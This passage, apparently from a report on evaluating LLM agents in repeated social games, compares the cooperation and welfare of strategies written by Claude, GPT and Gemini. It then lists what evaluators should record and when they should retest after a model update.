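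Even without copying, welfare did not change in proportion to the mix of collective and selfish strategies. In the public goods game, welfare collapsed for Claude and GPT when the share of collective strategies in a group fell to around 40%. Gemini's strategies maintained good welfare even when all of them were selfish. Yet across all possible histories of the other players' moves, Gemini's collective strategies cooperated only 39% of the time, compared with 68% for Claude's and 67% for GPT's. Averages over all histories are a poor way to forecast behavior because agents that start by cooperating rarely reach most of those histories.

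In both studies by Willis and colleagues, the models wrote a program once instead of choosing each move themselves. This makes forecasting easier, since an evaluator can run the actual programs against each other before deployment. The results may not carry over to models that decide round by round. They also depend on how users choose what to copy. Willis and colleagues present the 2026 results as a sign of where that selection pressure leads, not as a prediction for any particular deployment.

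### What to record and when to test again

To make a forecast that others can check, the evaluator should record:

- the exact model version, the date, the sampling settings and whether the model reasons before answering
- the full prompt, including any persona and the description of the partner
- the payoffs, the group size and what the model knows about the length of the game
- what the agent remembers from one game to the next, and the order in which it met its partners
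- both players' moves in every round, with unreadable answers marked
- the forecast itself, written down before the games it predicts

The evaluator needs a record of individual moves, because averages are not enough to recover the conditional rates or test a longer rule. For a deployed population, the evaluator also needs to know the share of each kind of agent and which agents play each other, and should update both as users switch models.

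Affonso's study found shifts between model versions, so a new version needs new tests even if the developer announces no change in social behaviour. A change to anything on the first four lines of the list also requires new tests. A provider may also change the model behind a name without notice, so it is worth running a short test at regular intervals.

That test can use written histories with one decision each. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in *p* from 93% to 83%, the evaluator needs about 160 independent decisions per version. If the rates or the model's first-round play have changed, the evaluator should run the full set of tests. A short test that finds no change is weaker evidence, because it covers only the situations in its histories.

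An update to one model also affects the forecasts for its partners. If reaction rules have predicted held-out pairings well, the evaluator can measure the new version's reaction rates and recalculate the forecasts from them. If the partners learn, the evaluator has to rerun the pairings that include the updated model. If the partners also carry memories between games, the evaluator has to repeat their later games with other partners too.
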